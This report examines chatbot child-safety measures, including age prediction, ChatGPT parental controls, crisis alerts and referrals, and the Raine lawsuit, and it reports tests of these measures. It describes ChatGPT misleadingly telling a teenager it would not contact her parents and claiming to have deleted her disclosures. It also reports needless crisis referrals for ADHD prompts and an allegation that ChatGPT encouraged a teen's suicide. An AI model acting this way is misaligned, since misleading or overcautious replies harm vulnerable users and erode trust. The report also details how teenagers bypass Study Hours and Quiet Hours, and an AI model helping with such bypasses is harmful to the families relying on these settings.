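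Separate Australian codes, most of which took effect on 9 March 2026, require online services to keep children away from pornography and self-harm material. Several chatbot companies have changed their services under pressure from the regulator or the law. JanitorAI chose to verify ages rather than block Australian users, Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026, and Chai ended free access. Regulation can therefore make companies act, but these changes don't yet show that fewer children get past the restrictions.

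eSafety does have a baseline that could help. In its 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 5% had at some point used an AI assistant or companion app meant for adults, and 2% had used an adult companion app. Repeating the survey would reveal more about the checks than a count of blocked accounts, provided it asked about recent use and not just whether someone had ever used such an app.

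### Inferring age from private conversations

People may tell a chatbot outright what a feed has to infer about their age, as they may with distress. They might mention a maths test tomorrow or a mother who won't let them go to a party. A classifier that uses these details could find teenagers whose hours and habits look like an adult's.

Age prediction could also make new kinds of errors with chatbots, because people talk to them about others. Parents ask about puberty, teachers plan lessons for 13-year-olds, and novelists write in a teenager's voice. A classifier that relied on topic alone could place all of them in the teen setting. To avoid this, it would need to work out whose life the conversation describes, which requires a closer reading of private messages than noting that someone asked about school.

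People may also change what they say. A girl who learns that she could lose access to a character by mentioning school might stop mentioning it. The chatbot would then also have less information for its replies, and might answer a question about dieting as if an adult had asked it. No published study appears to have measured this effect.

Age prediction intrudes on adults' privacy too, because a company has to examine everyone's accounts to find the minors. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that an AI account may become one of the most personally sensitive accounts people have, and that chats deserve protection like that given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He also described OpenAI's plan to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT. He accepted that asking adults for ID in some cases would compromise their privacy, but called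 it "a worthy tradeoff" for protecting teenagers.

Critics doubt that every company can be trusted with the data collected for age checks. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that IDs and face scans make checks more reliable but give companies sensitive information, which smaller firms might be tempted to use for advertising. It notes that Character.AI's privacy terms allowed the company to share user data with advertising partners. The Center wants outside auditors to test OpenAI's prediction system and cites the European Data Protection Board's principle that age checks should be "the least intrusive possible".

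The companies reply that they never see the documents. OpenAI says that Persona deletes selfies and IDs within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. According to PiunikaWeb, Character.AI says much the same, and adds that most users will never need to submit an ID because existing signals will be enough. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* goes further, saying the company will work only with suppliers whose facial age estimation runs entirely on the user's device. JanitorAI offers a video selfie that is also processed on the device.

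These answers about IDs and selfies are reasonable, but they do not settle the objection to inferring age from chats. Relying on existing signals spares people from uploading a passport, but it puts their past activity to a new use. OpenAI lets users avoid prediction by verifying their age, but this replaces one disclosure with another and isn't available on every account. It is unclear from OpenAI's help page whether the classifier uses the text of conversations or only broad topic labels, which would be considerably less intrusive.

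OpenAI could test whether using conversation topics to predict age improves the results enough to justify the loss of privacy. It could run the classifier with and without topics on accounts whose owners have verified their ages, then publish how many more minors it correctly identifies and how many more adults it wrongly flags when it uses them. People who verify their ages are not typical users, so the company would need to recruit others too. If topics add little, the case for using them is weak. In the Institute's test, no account was reclassified after a week of talk about puberty and middle school.

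## Parental controls and alerts to parents

Once a company knows that a user is a minor, it can also involve a parent. Parental controls begin with linking the teenager's account to a parent's. The parent can then change settings, for instance by turning off image generation, and may receive alerts when the company thinks something is wrong.

### Why most crises would not reach a parent

For an alert to reach a parent, the family has to link accounts and set them up correctly, and the company has to detect the crisis. The share of crises that parents hear about is the product of three rates:

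reach = adoption × correct setup × detection

Suppose 10,000 teenagers tell a chatbot in one month that they are thinking about suicide. If 10% have linked accounts, 80% of those accounts are set up correctly, and the company detects half the crises on them, 400 parents get an alert. The table shows what would happen if the company improved its detection or persuaded more families to link (all the rates are invented):

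| Scenario | Adoption | Correct setup | Detection | Parents alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 50% | 400 |
| Perfect detection | 10% | 80% | 100% | 800 |
| Three times the adoption | 30% | 80% | 50% | 1,200 |
| Both | 30% | 80% | 100% | 2,400 |

Even if detection were perfect, 92% of these parents would get no alert at the current adoption rate. The relevant rate is adoption among teenagers in crisis, which may differ from the average. Worried parents may be more likely to ask to link accounts, but teenagers with something to hide may also be more likely to refuse.

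Settings don't depend on detection, so only the first two rates limit their reach.

### Few families on social media use supervision

At first, Instagram's supervision tools worked only if both the parent and the teenager opted in. ABC News' *Keeping children safe on social media* reports that Meta wanted to balance safety with autonomy. Instagram also suggested supervision to teenagers just after they blocked someone, when they might be more open to a parent's help.

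Fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022, and only a single-digit percentage of the parents involved had changed any settings, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. The figures came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Post's article, *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*, also reported that child-safety experts inside Meta had long warned against relying on such features.

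Snapchat's numbers were lower still. In written answers to the US Senate, Spiegel (2024), the chief executive of Snapchat's parent company, said that about 200,000 parents used its Family Center and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts. He reported an average of 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide in 2023, so the linked teenagers equalled about 0.7% of that number. He didn't say which countries the linked accounts came from. In *Written Senate Congressional Testimony of Evan Spiegel*, Spiegel (2024) said that more than 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat, so even if every linked teenager was American, they made up at most about 2% of that group.

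Parental controls may also go largely unused in virtual reality. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher who has accused the company of neglecting young users, told the Senate that Meta's data showed people in VR overwhelmingly did not use parental supervision.

Adoption has since risen on Instagram, where the number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision more than doubled in a year, according to Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026). Meta gave no starting figure, so the rise could have been from 2% to 5% or from 20% to 50%. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in August 2026 that he couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the percentage of teen accounts with parental controls on, SBS reports.

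The rise may be partly because teenagers now have something to gain from involving a parent. Since 2024, Meta has put teenagers in Teen Accounts, which have restrictions already switched on, and they need a parent's permission to leave the default content setting.

### Project MYST

Low adoption would matter less if supervision clearly helped the families who used it. The American Bazaar describes evidence on this from an internal Meta study, disclosed in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over whether social-media companies had designed addictive products. Meta ran the study, the Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends survey (Project MYST), with the University of Chicago.

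The researchers surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. Parental and household factors had little association with how attentive teenagers said they were to their own social-media use. This was true whether parents or teenagers described the supervision. Teenagers who had been through stressful events were more likely to have trouble moderating their use.

The American Bazaar takes this to mean that parental controls make little difference, but a survey can't establish that because parents don't supervise at random. Suppose half of the 1,000 teenagers struggle to control their use and would score 4 out of 10 for attentiveness without supervision, while the other half would score 8. Parents are more likely to step in when a teenager is struggling, so they supervise 300 of the first group and 200 of the second. If supervision raises each supervised teenager's score by 0.8, the supervised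 and unsupervised groups both average 6.4, and the survey would find no association even though supervision had helped everyone who had it.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction if the parents who use supervision are those who already talk to their children about phone use. Meta could test supervision better by inviting a random group of families to use it and comparing all of them, including those who decline, with families it didn't invite.

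The survey may also have been too small to show much about Instagram's own tools. If its families resembled Instagram's users at the end of 2022, fewer than 100 of the 1,000 teenagers would have had supervision switched on. Comparing 100 teenagers with 900 others gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of measure. Attentiveness is also only one of the things supervision might affect. For example, a parent who uses the tools to see whom a child is messaging may be worried about strangers rather than screen time.

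Meta's lawyers argued that the study was meant only to learn whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, and that it did not measure addiction. Mosseri testified that he remembered little about it beyond its name, although a document appeared to show that he had approved it. He acknowledged that Meta had not published the findings.

A month earlier, in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta had accused plaintiffs' lawyers of quoting its documents selectively. It pointed out that parents could limit a teenager to as little as 15 minutes a day, and said that teenagers moved into Teen Accounts spent less time on Instagram overnight. The overnight claim concerns restrictions that Meta itself switches on, so it is little evidence of what supervision by parents does. The lawyers' point about the study's scope is fair, but evidence that supervision works is still missing.

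### Linking and settings in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. To link their accounts, a parent sends an invitation that the teenager must accept, or the teenager invites the parent (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Either of them can end the link at any time, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. If the teenager ends the link, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage settings or receive alerts.

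While the accounts are linked, the teenager can see the parent's choices but not change them. Most of the defaults leave features on:

| Setting | Default after linking |
|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On |
| Use of chats to improve OpenAI's models | On |
| Saved memories | On in most regions |
| Voice and image generation | On |
| Study mode and Study Hours | Off |
| Quiet Hours | Off |

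A parent who only links accounts will get alerts but will not have set limits on when the teenager can use ChatGPT.

In 2025, linking a teenager's account to a parent's switched on extra protections against graphic material, romantic role-play and extreme beauty ideals. OpenAI now applies these protections to every account it identifies as a teenager's, linked or not. Linking can weaken them, because a parent may be able to turn off "Reduce sensitive content", which a teenager can't do alone.

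Some settings are also weaker than they sound. Study Hours starts new chats in a tutoring mode during hours the parent chooses, by putting "@study" in front of each message. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that a teenager could delete the prefix once per chat and continue in ordinary ChatGPT, which then completed every assignment the testers gave it. OpenAI's help page says that Study Hours only affects how chats begin, but a parent could easily assume that it keeps the teenager in tutoring mode. Changing the device's time zone also bypassed Quiet Hours.

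Parental controls can also take effect late. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, found delays in some of the original controls when it tested them with a simulated teen account in November 2025. OpenAI still warns that a change may apply only to new conversations, so a parent who turns off memory because of one worrying chat may leave that chat running under the old setting.

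In principle, settings like these carry over easily from social media to chatbots, because they apply to accounts and both products have them. The bypasses are ordinary engineering faults, and OpenAI could fix them by enforcing the schedule on its own servers.

### What companies tell parents

Alerts are harder to apply to chatbots. When OpenAI's software detects a possible crisis in a teenager's chats, trained staff review it. If they find a serious concern, the company contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert briefly describes the type of concern but includes no part of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript afterwards.

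OpenAI's first alerts to parents covered self-harm. A 13 July 2026 update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch post, announced an alert for when OpenAI bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. The company says it doesn't intend the alert to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. It added eating-disorder alerts in September and is gradually adding notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over concerns about violence.

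Other companies give parents different information:

| Product | What the parent receives | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | General topics that shape the teenager's feed | Parent opens the supervision tools |
| Instagram | Alert about suicide or self-harm | Repeated searches within a short period |
| Meta AI | Broad topics from the past seven days of chats | Parent opens the Insights tab |
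| Character.AI | Time spent and most-used characters | Weekly email |
| ChatGPT | Type of safety concern | Detection, and staff review for self-harm and eating disorders |

Character.AI introduced its weekly email to parents in March 2025. The teenager sets it up by entering a parent's address. A parent might usefully learn that a daughter spent nine hours with one character, but the email leaves out the content of their chats.

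Parents can see slightly more about their child's chats with Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Shrivastava explains in *Meta rolls out parental monitoring of kid's AI chats* that a parent can open a category such as "Health and Wellbeing" and see that mental health came up. The list includes topics the chatbot refused to discuss. But a psychology essay and a plea for help could both appear as mental health, so a parent still has to ask the child which it was. Meta links to suggested questions for starting that conversation and was also working on alerts for chats about suicide and self-harm.

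### Four alerts and a dozen silent accounts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's alerts by creating more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linking each to a parent's account before any conversation began. Testers played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. They played each teenager on several accounts, varying the length from under five minutes to 45 minutes, or an hour in two cases. Every conversation included explicit disclosures, starting within the first few exchanges.

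None of the accounts produced an alert. OpenAI had told the Institute that it aims to notify parents within an hour.

The Institute did receive four alerts during its broader tests of how ChatGPT responds to mental-health prompts:

| | Before ChatGPT for Teens | After |
|---|---|---|
| Age on the account | 13 | 13 |
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
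| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis disclosure | Within the hour of testing on the topic |

The ratio of four alerts to 792 serious prompts is misleadingly low, since one alert per crisis might be enough and nobody would want hundreds. The three-day delay is a clearer failure. Neither of the later alerts showed when the conversation had taken place, and OpenAI sent no further alerts as the testers went on discussing the same subjects. A parent who received one could not have told whether the danger had passed days earlier or was continuing.

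The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on weeks of accumulated history than on how serious a disclosure is. Its results only partly support this. One of the earlier alerts arrived three hours after the first crisis disclosure. The self-harm alert from the later period came on 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, so the account had only days of history unless testers had already been using it.

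OpenAI blames the missing alerts on the three-hour wait after linking. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*.

The strength of his reply as evidence depends on how many accounts he meant by "several." Suppose OpenAI's system catches half of all such crises once a link is active. If three accounts had been linked for long enough, the chance that none would trigger an alert is 12.5%. With eight accounts, it falls to about 0.4%. As in the age-prediction test, the accounts were not independent, so the real odds would be less extreme. The Institute could largely settle the matter by publishing when it linked each account and when each conversation took place. The dates would also show whether any eating-disorder sessions came before 10 September,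 when alerts for eating disorders went live.

Even if OpenAI is right, the delay before alerts begin is a serious weakness. A parent may link accounts on the evening they learn their child is in trouble, and they would get no alerts for the first few hours. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether a crisis during that time triggers a late alert or none.

Faster alerts are possible. When the Institute tested mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The Institute accepts that a product as large as ChatGPT might reasonably work differently. Human review takes time, and rushing it would probably cause more false alarms.

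### Telling a chatbot in confidence

Social-media alerts to parents usually rely on indirect evidence. Instagram notifies a supervising parent when a teenager repeatedly tries to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). The teenager might be in danger, or worried about a friend. Instagram blocks these searches and offers helplines, so the alert may be the only evidence the parent has.

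A conversation with a chatbot can give much clearer grounds for an alert than a search can. One of the Institute's testers wrote that she had found a blade at school, had cut herself before and now wanted to cut deeper. But teenagers write such things only because they confide in chatbots, and an alert breaks that confidence. Leaving out the transcript helps, though a teenager will still know what she wrote and may assume that her parents have read it.

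Therapists face the same conflict. They commonly tell a young patient at the start that their conversations are private unless someone is in serious danger. The patient can then decide what to say, and she should not be completely surprised if the therapist calls her parents.

In one of the Institute's tests, ChatGPT did the reverse, telling a 16-year-old on a linked account that it was nonjudgmental and would not contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. This may be narrowly true, since OpenAI's staff decide whether to send an alert. But a teenager would take it as a promise, and if her parents then heard from OpenAI, she would have good reason not to trust a chatbot, or perhaps a counsellor, the next time.

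OpenAI could avoid this by training the model to answer accurately when a teenager asks who will find out. But some teenagers would then say less or move to a chatbot not linked to a parent. They would not trigger alerts, and they might also miss any help offered in the conversation. It isn't known how many would do this. A company could find out by showing a clear notice to a random half of newly linked teenagers, then comparing how often each group disclosed distress and how many in each group unlinked.

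Protecting a teenager's privacy also makes alerts harder for parents to interpret. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm, and a father who gets an alert without a transcript can't easily tell whether his son was desperate or writing a short story. Adding the time of the conversation, as the Institute recommends, would help him without revealing much more. Letting him read the whole chat would settle the question but also expose whatever else his son had written there about friends, sex or the family.

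### When the parent is the danger

Some teenagers are in distress because of a parent. One of the Institute's invented characters was Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old living with an abusive father. During the test she told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. The Institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure for her account, as it did for all the others, but not alerting her father may have been safer for her. The test can't show whether OpenAI's reviewers would have recognized the danger and withheld an alert, because no alert came on any account.

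OpenAI says it shares only the information a parent needs to protect a teenager's safety. That limit would not help Amara much, because a single line about suicide could provoke her father. She could unlink her account, but OpenAI would tell him. She also could not add a second adult, because a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time.

This problem is milder on social media. A search alert could also reach an abusive father, but a search rarely reveals that he is abusive. With a chatbot, the message that triggers the alert may also describe the abuse, which is a reason not to send the alert. Reviewers therefore need a rule for such cases and someone other than the parent to contact. In 2025 OpenAI said it was working out when to involve emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. That example doesn't cover a parent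 who can be reached but is himself the threat.

One alternative to alerting parents would be to extend OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature to teenagers. The feature lets an adult choose one person whom the company may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. A teenager could name an aunt or a school counsellor. The teenage version would need its own safeguards, because a teenager might be pressured into naming someone who is exploiting her. Some parents would also object to being bypassed. But for a girl like Amara it would be safer than an alert to her father, and some teenagers who would otherwise refuse to link accounts might agree to alerts.

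### Families who never link

A teenager without a linked account still gets ChatGPT's teen protections if OpenAI knows her age, but her parents won't receive alerts. OpenAI doesn't report how many teenagers have linked accounts in either its launch post or its help page. If the share is similar to Instagram's in 2022 or Snapchat's in 2024, alerts currently cover a small minority of teenagers.

The Institute suggests either finding another way to reach the families of unlinked teenagers or making linking compulsory. Compulsory linking would raise nominal adoption to nearly 100%, but it would shut out teenagers whose parents are absent, hostile or uninterested. It would also give many others a reason to register as adults, which OpenAI's age prediction may not detect.

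Parents may also get further by setting rules with their children. Stephen Balkam, who heads the Family Online Safety Institute, told Fortune (2025) that children are far more likely to accept rules they have helped to set. His advice comes from experience rather than a trial, but it fits a system that teenagers can leave whenever they like.

A chatbot could also do more than a feed to encourage teenagers to link their accounts to a parent's. Instagram has to guess when a teenager might welcome a parent's help, and it chose the moment after she blocks someone. A chatbot could bring up linking when a teenager says she wishes her mother knew how bad things were, explain exactly what her mother would and wouldn't see, and help her write the invitation. If she didn't want to link accounts, the chatbot could help her work out what to say to her mother instead.

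## Detecting a crisis and directing the user to help

In crisis routing, a company detects signs of acute distress and directs the conversation to a safer model, a hotline or a person. Alerts to parents require linked accounts, but a company can show a helpline number to any user whose distress its software detects.

### Helplines in search results and feeds

Google and other search engines show a helpline number above the results for many searches about suicide. Since 2017, Facebook has used software to look for posts and live videos that suggest someone is suicidal. The software passes likely cases to human reviewers, who can send the person a list of resources or, in urgent cases, ask the emergency services to check on them. It also looks at comments, because friends who write "Are you OK?" may have noticed something that isn't obvious from the post alone.

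A chatbot conversation has no friends looking on, so the company has only the user's own words to go by.

Showing a helpline notice is much easier than finding out whether it helped. A click on the number doesn't show whether the person got through or felt safer, and someone who ignores the notice may still call the next day. A holdout experiment would mean hiding a helpline from people who might be suicidal, which would be hard to justify. A company could instead randomly vary the notice's wording or position and ask the helpline how many calls each version brought in.

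What the user sees after the notice also matters. In the TikTok audit, accounts that had searched for help with depression kept receiving potentially harmful videos. A chatbot company has more control over what comes next, because its own model writes it.

### From a message to a referral

Character.AI's first version resembled a search notice. In October 2024 the company said it had added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline when they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. A list of phrases is easy to implement and predictable, but it will miss someone who says goodbye without using any of them. On a role-playing service, fictional dialogue may also trigger the pop-up.

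ChatGPT relies more on the language model itself. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trains the model to refuse instructions for self-harm, respond with empathy, and direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help. It refers users in the United States to the 988 crisis line, users in Britain to the Samaritans, and users elsewhere to an international directory of helplines. Separate classifiers check the model's replies and block those that break its safety rules, with stricter protection for minors and people who haven't logged in. OpenAI admitted that some replies got past this check, usually because the classifier rated the content as less serious than it was.

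OpenAI introduced human review later for self-harm than for violence. In August 2025, a small team at OpenAI reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt someone else. The team could ban the account or, if the threat was imminent, refer the case to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. In September 2025, it began reviewing teenagers' conversations so that it could alert their parents, and it introduced a similar system for adults in May 2026.

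OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the adult version. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person, and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. The company tries to have trained reviewers look at the case within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice that includes none of the conversation. A teenager might not be warned before an alert goes out. For example, ChatGPT told one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers that it wouldn't contact her parents.

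An adult who hasn't named anyone to contact gets encouragement and a helpline number, but must call it herself. Whether OpenAI should send emergency services to her is a hard question. A visit might save her life, but police could also come to her door because the software mistook a short story for a crisis. As with alerts to parents, people may also confide less in the chatbot.

### Switching to another model

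OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said that in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. ChatGPT already had a router, software that chose between fast models and reasoning models for each conversation, and OpenAI planned to make it respond to signs of acute distress as well.

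Testing began later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router worked message by message and that any switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

This arrangement did not last long. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company updated its default model on 3 October to handle distress better. CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* (2025) reports that the sensitive parts of conversations would go to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model. By December OpenAI had stopped sending such conversations to its reasoning model, Gizmodo reports, partly because it considered the newer GPT-5.2 Instant better equipped for them. It is unclear how many still reached a reasoning model between October and December.

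The change may have been an improvement, since a frightened person gets a quicker answer and a better default model protects people whom the router would have missed. But Gizmodo describes it as part of a move to save money, and OpenAI originally argued that reasoning models were more reliable. Running the same crisis conversations through both kinds of model could show which handles them better. The results OpenAI published in October compare the updated default model only with earlier default models.

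Switching models message by message can also miss context. Suppose a girl writes that she can't go on, and a minute later asks for help with a message to her sister. A router that judged the second request alone would send it back to the ordinary model, even though the first message changes what the second might mean.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's own estimates of how many people show signs of crisis and how well the updated model responds. The last two columns give the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards in automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic:

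| Topic | Users in a week | Messages | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The 0.15% for suicide covers users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out people who only hint at it. Some users appear in more than one row. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI figures that the Youth AI Safety Institute cites. If the share has stayed the same, 0.15% would be about 1.5 million people a week.

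OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in real use. In automated tests, failures fell from 23% to 9%, a similar proportional drop. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable replies. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the 9% failure rate doesn't mean that 9% of real replies are bad.

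OpenAI wrote the standards, built the tests and reported the results, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements on real conversations. Its clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply only 71 to 77% of the time, and chance alone would produce 50% agreement if half the replies were good. Experts applying the same standards could therefore easily have reached a somewhat different figure from a reported score of 91%.

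### Most alarms are false

As in age prediction, false alarms pile up when the group being sought is small, and people in crisis are a far smaller group than minors. The share of flagged users who really are in crisis is:

share = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of users in crisis, d is the proportion of them that the detector catches, and f is the proportion of everyone else that it wrongly flags. Take a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are in crisis. If the detector catches 90%, it finds 1,350 of them and misses 150. The rest depends on the false-alarm rate (the detector's rates are invented):

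| False-alarm rate | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged users in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about seven out of eight flagged users are not in crisis. These users may be writing a novel, worrying about a friend or describing something that happened years ago. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

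This also limits what human reviewers can do. With a billion weekly users, the detector in the first row would flag about 11 million people a week. If each review took ten minutes, checking them all would take about 54,000 people working 35 hours a week. An alert only needs review when there is a parent or trusted contact to notify. Even if only one user in a hundred had one, the reviews would take about 540 people, and OpenAI describes its team as small.

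A second, stricter filter would help. If it kept 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false alarms from the first row, reviewers would see 1,215 true cases and about 500 false ones for every million users, so 71% of the people they looked at would be in crisis. However, the system would miss 285 people instead of 150. The real result would probably be worse, because the second filter is likely to misclassify the same conversations as the first.

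As with age estimates, the evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A line with a helpline number would only briefly irritate a novelist who didn't need it, so the first, loose filter is enough to trigger it. Sending someone to the user's home should require much stronger evidence, including a person's judgement.

False alarms can also distort the prevalence figures. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 0.1% of users even if nobody was in crisis, which is two-thirds of OpenAI's 0.15% estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly, but doesn't explain how it corrected for false alarms.

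### What ChatGPT for Teens told users in crisis

The Institute's referral test covered the 201 prompts for which its psychiatrists thought a crisis resource was necessary. The testers ran them on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that referred the user to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%. The share that included at least one of a hotline, a professional or a general medical service fell from 77% to 74%. The share that suggested talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

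The drop in replies with any resource amounts to about six prompts out of 201 and could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in referrals to hotlines and the seven-point rise in referrals to trusted adults are less likely to be chance, but the comparison can't show that the teen mode caused any of these changes.

The average also hides large differences between topics:

| Topic | Named a hotline before | Named a hotline after |
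|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource both before and after the launch. Before the launch, 88% also offered a hotline, so every reply with a resource must have included a hotline. Afterwards, about one in eight of the replies with a resource offered only a professional or a medical service. That is worse for a teenager who is suicidal at two in the morning, when a crisis line will answer and a therapist's office won't. The 12% of replies that offered nothing are more worrying, and the 88% that did offer a resource fall well short of the Institute's own standard of 95%.

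A missing hotline isn't always a mistake. A 13-year-old with an eating disorder may need a paediatrician more than a crisis counsellor, and telling her mother may help more than a phone number, if she can safely tell her. The later eating-disorder replies pointed to some resource 83% of the time, up from 78%. The Institute's experts judged much of the content of the later crisis replies clinically sound, and the resources ChatGPT named were up to date. ChatGPT also generally refused to help with self-harm or restrictive eating.

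ChatGPT left out hotlines for depression, but it gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which the psychiatrists thought called for one. A single unneeded referral does little harm, but a teenager who gets one every time she asks about concentrating in class may stop reading them and miss one that matters.

OpenAI could not have fixed both problems by moving one threshold, because that would have raised or lowered referrals for depression and ADHD together. The company needs to adjust how ChatGPT responds to each condition separately, as the Institute recommends.

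### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly name a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

A longer conversation is more likely to include an unsafe reply, even if the chatbot's safeguards don't weaken as it goes on. If each reply has a 99.5% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that every reply is safe is 90% for a conversation of 20 replies but only 37% for one of 200. People in distress may well have conversations that long. A search engine's helpline notice doesn't have this problem, because each search starts afresh.

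Two months later OpenAI reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI didn't specify in its post whether the figure counts whole conversations or single replies. If over 95% of conversations had no unsafe replies, the result is good for such a hard test, but if the figure counts single replies, up to one reply in 20 could be unsafe.

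OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a further update, "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations if a serious concern arises. They address the case of the girl who talks about wanting to die in one chat and makes an ambiguous request in the next. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

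In the company's own tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. The company didn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT overcautious for several conversations without the user knowing why.

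The Institute found a problem that the summaries may not fix. One tester described going without sleep for three days, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it all. ChatGPT recommended speaking to an adult, but also said, "Okay, I've removed those disclosures from memory." A safety summary might survive such a request, since OpenAI treats it as separate from long-term memory. But OpenAI was using the summaries for self-harm and harm to others, so a conversation about psychosis might not have produced one.

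### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, on the same day as the company's post about weakening safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

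OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing that November, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company added that he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of the product.

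The courts have so far dealt with procedure. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits over ChatGPT and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. Coordination does not decide what happened in any of the cases, and in November 2026 Hindustan Times was still reporting the Raine case as an allegation and a denial.

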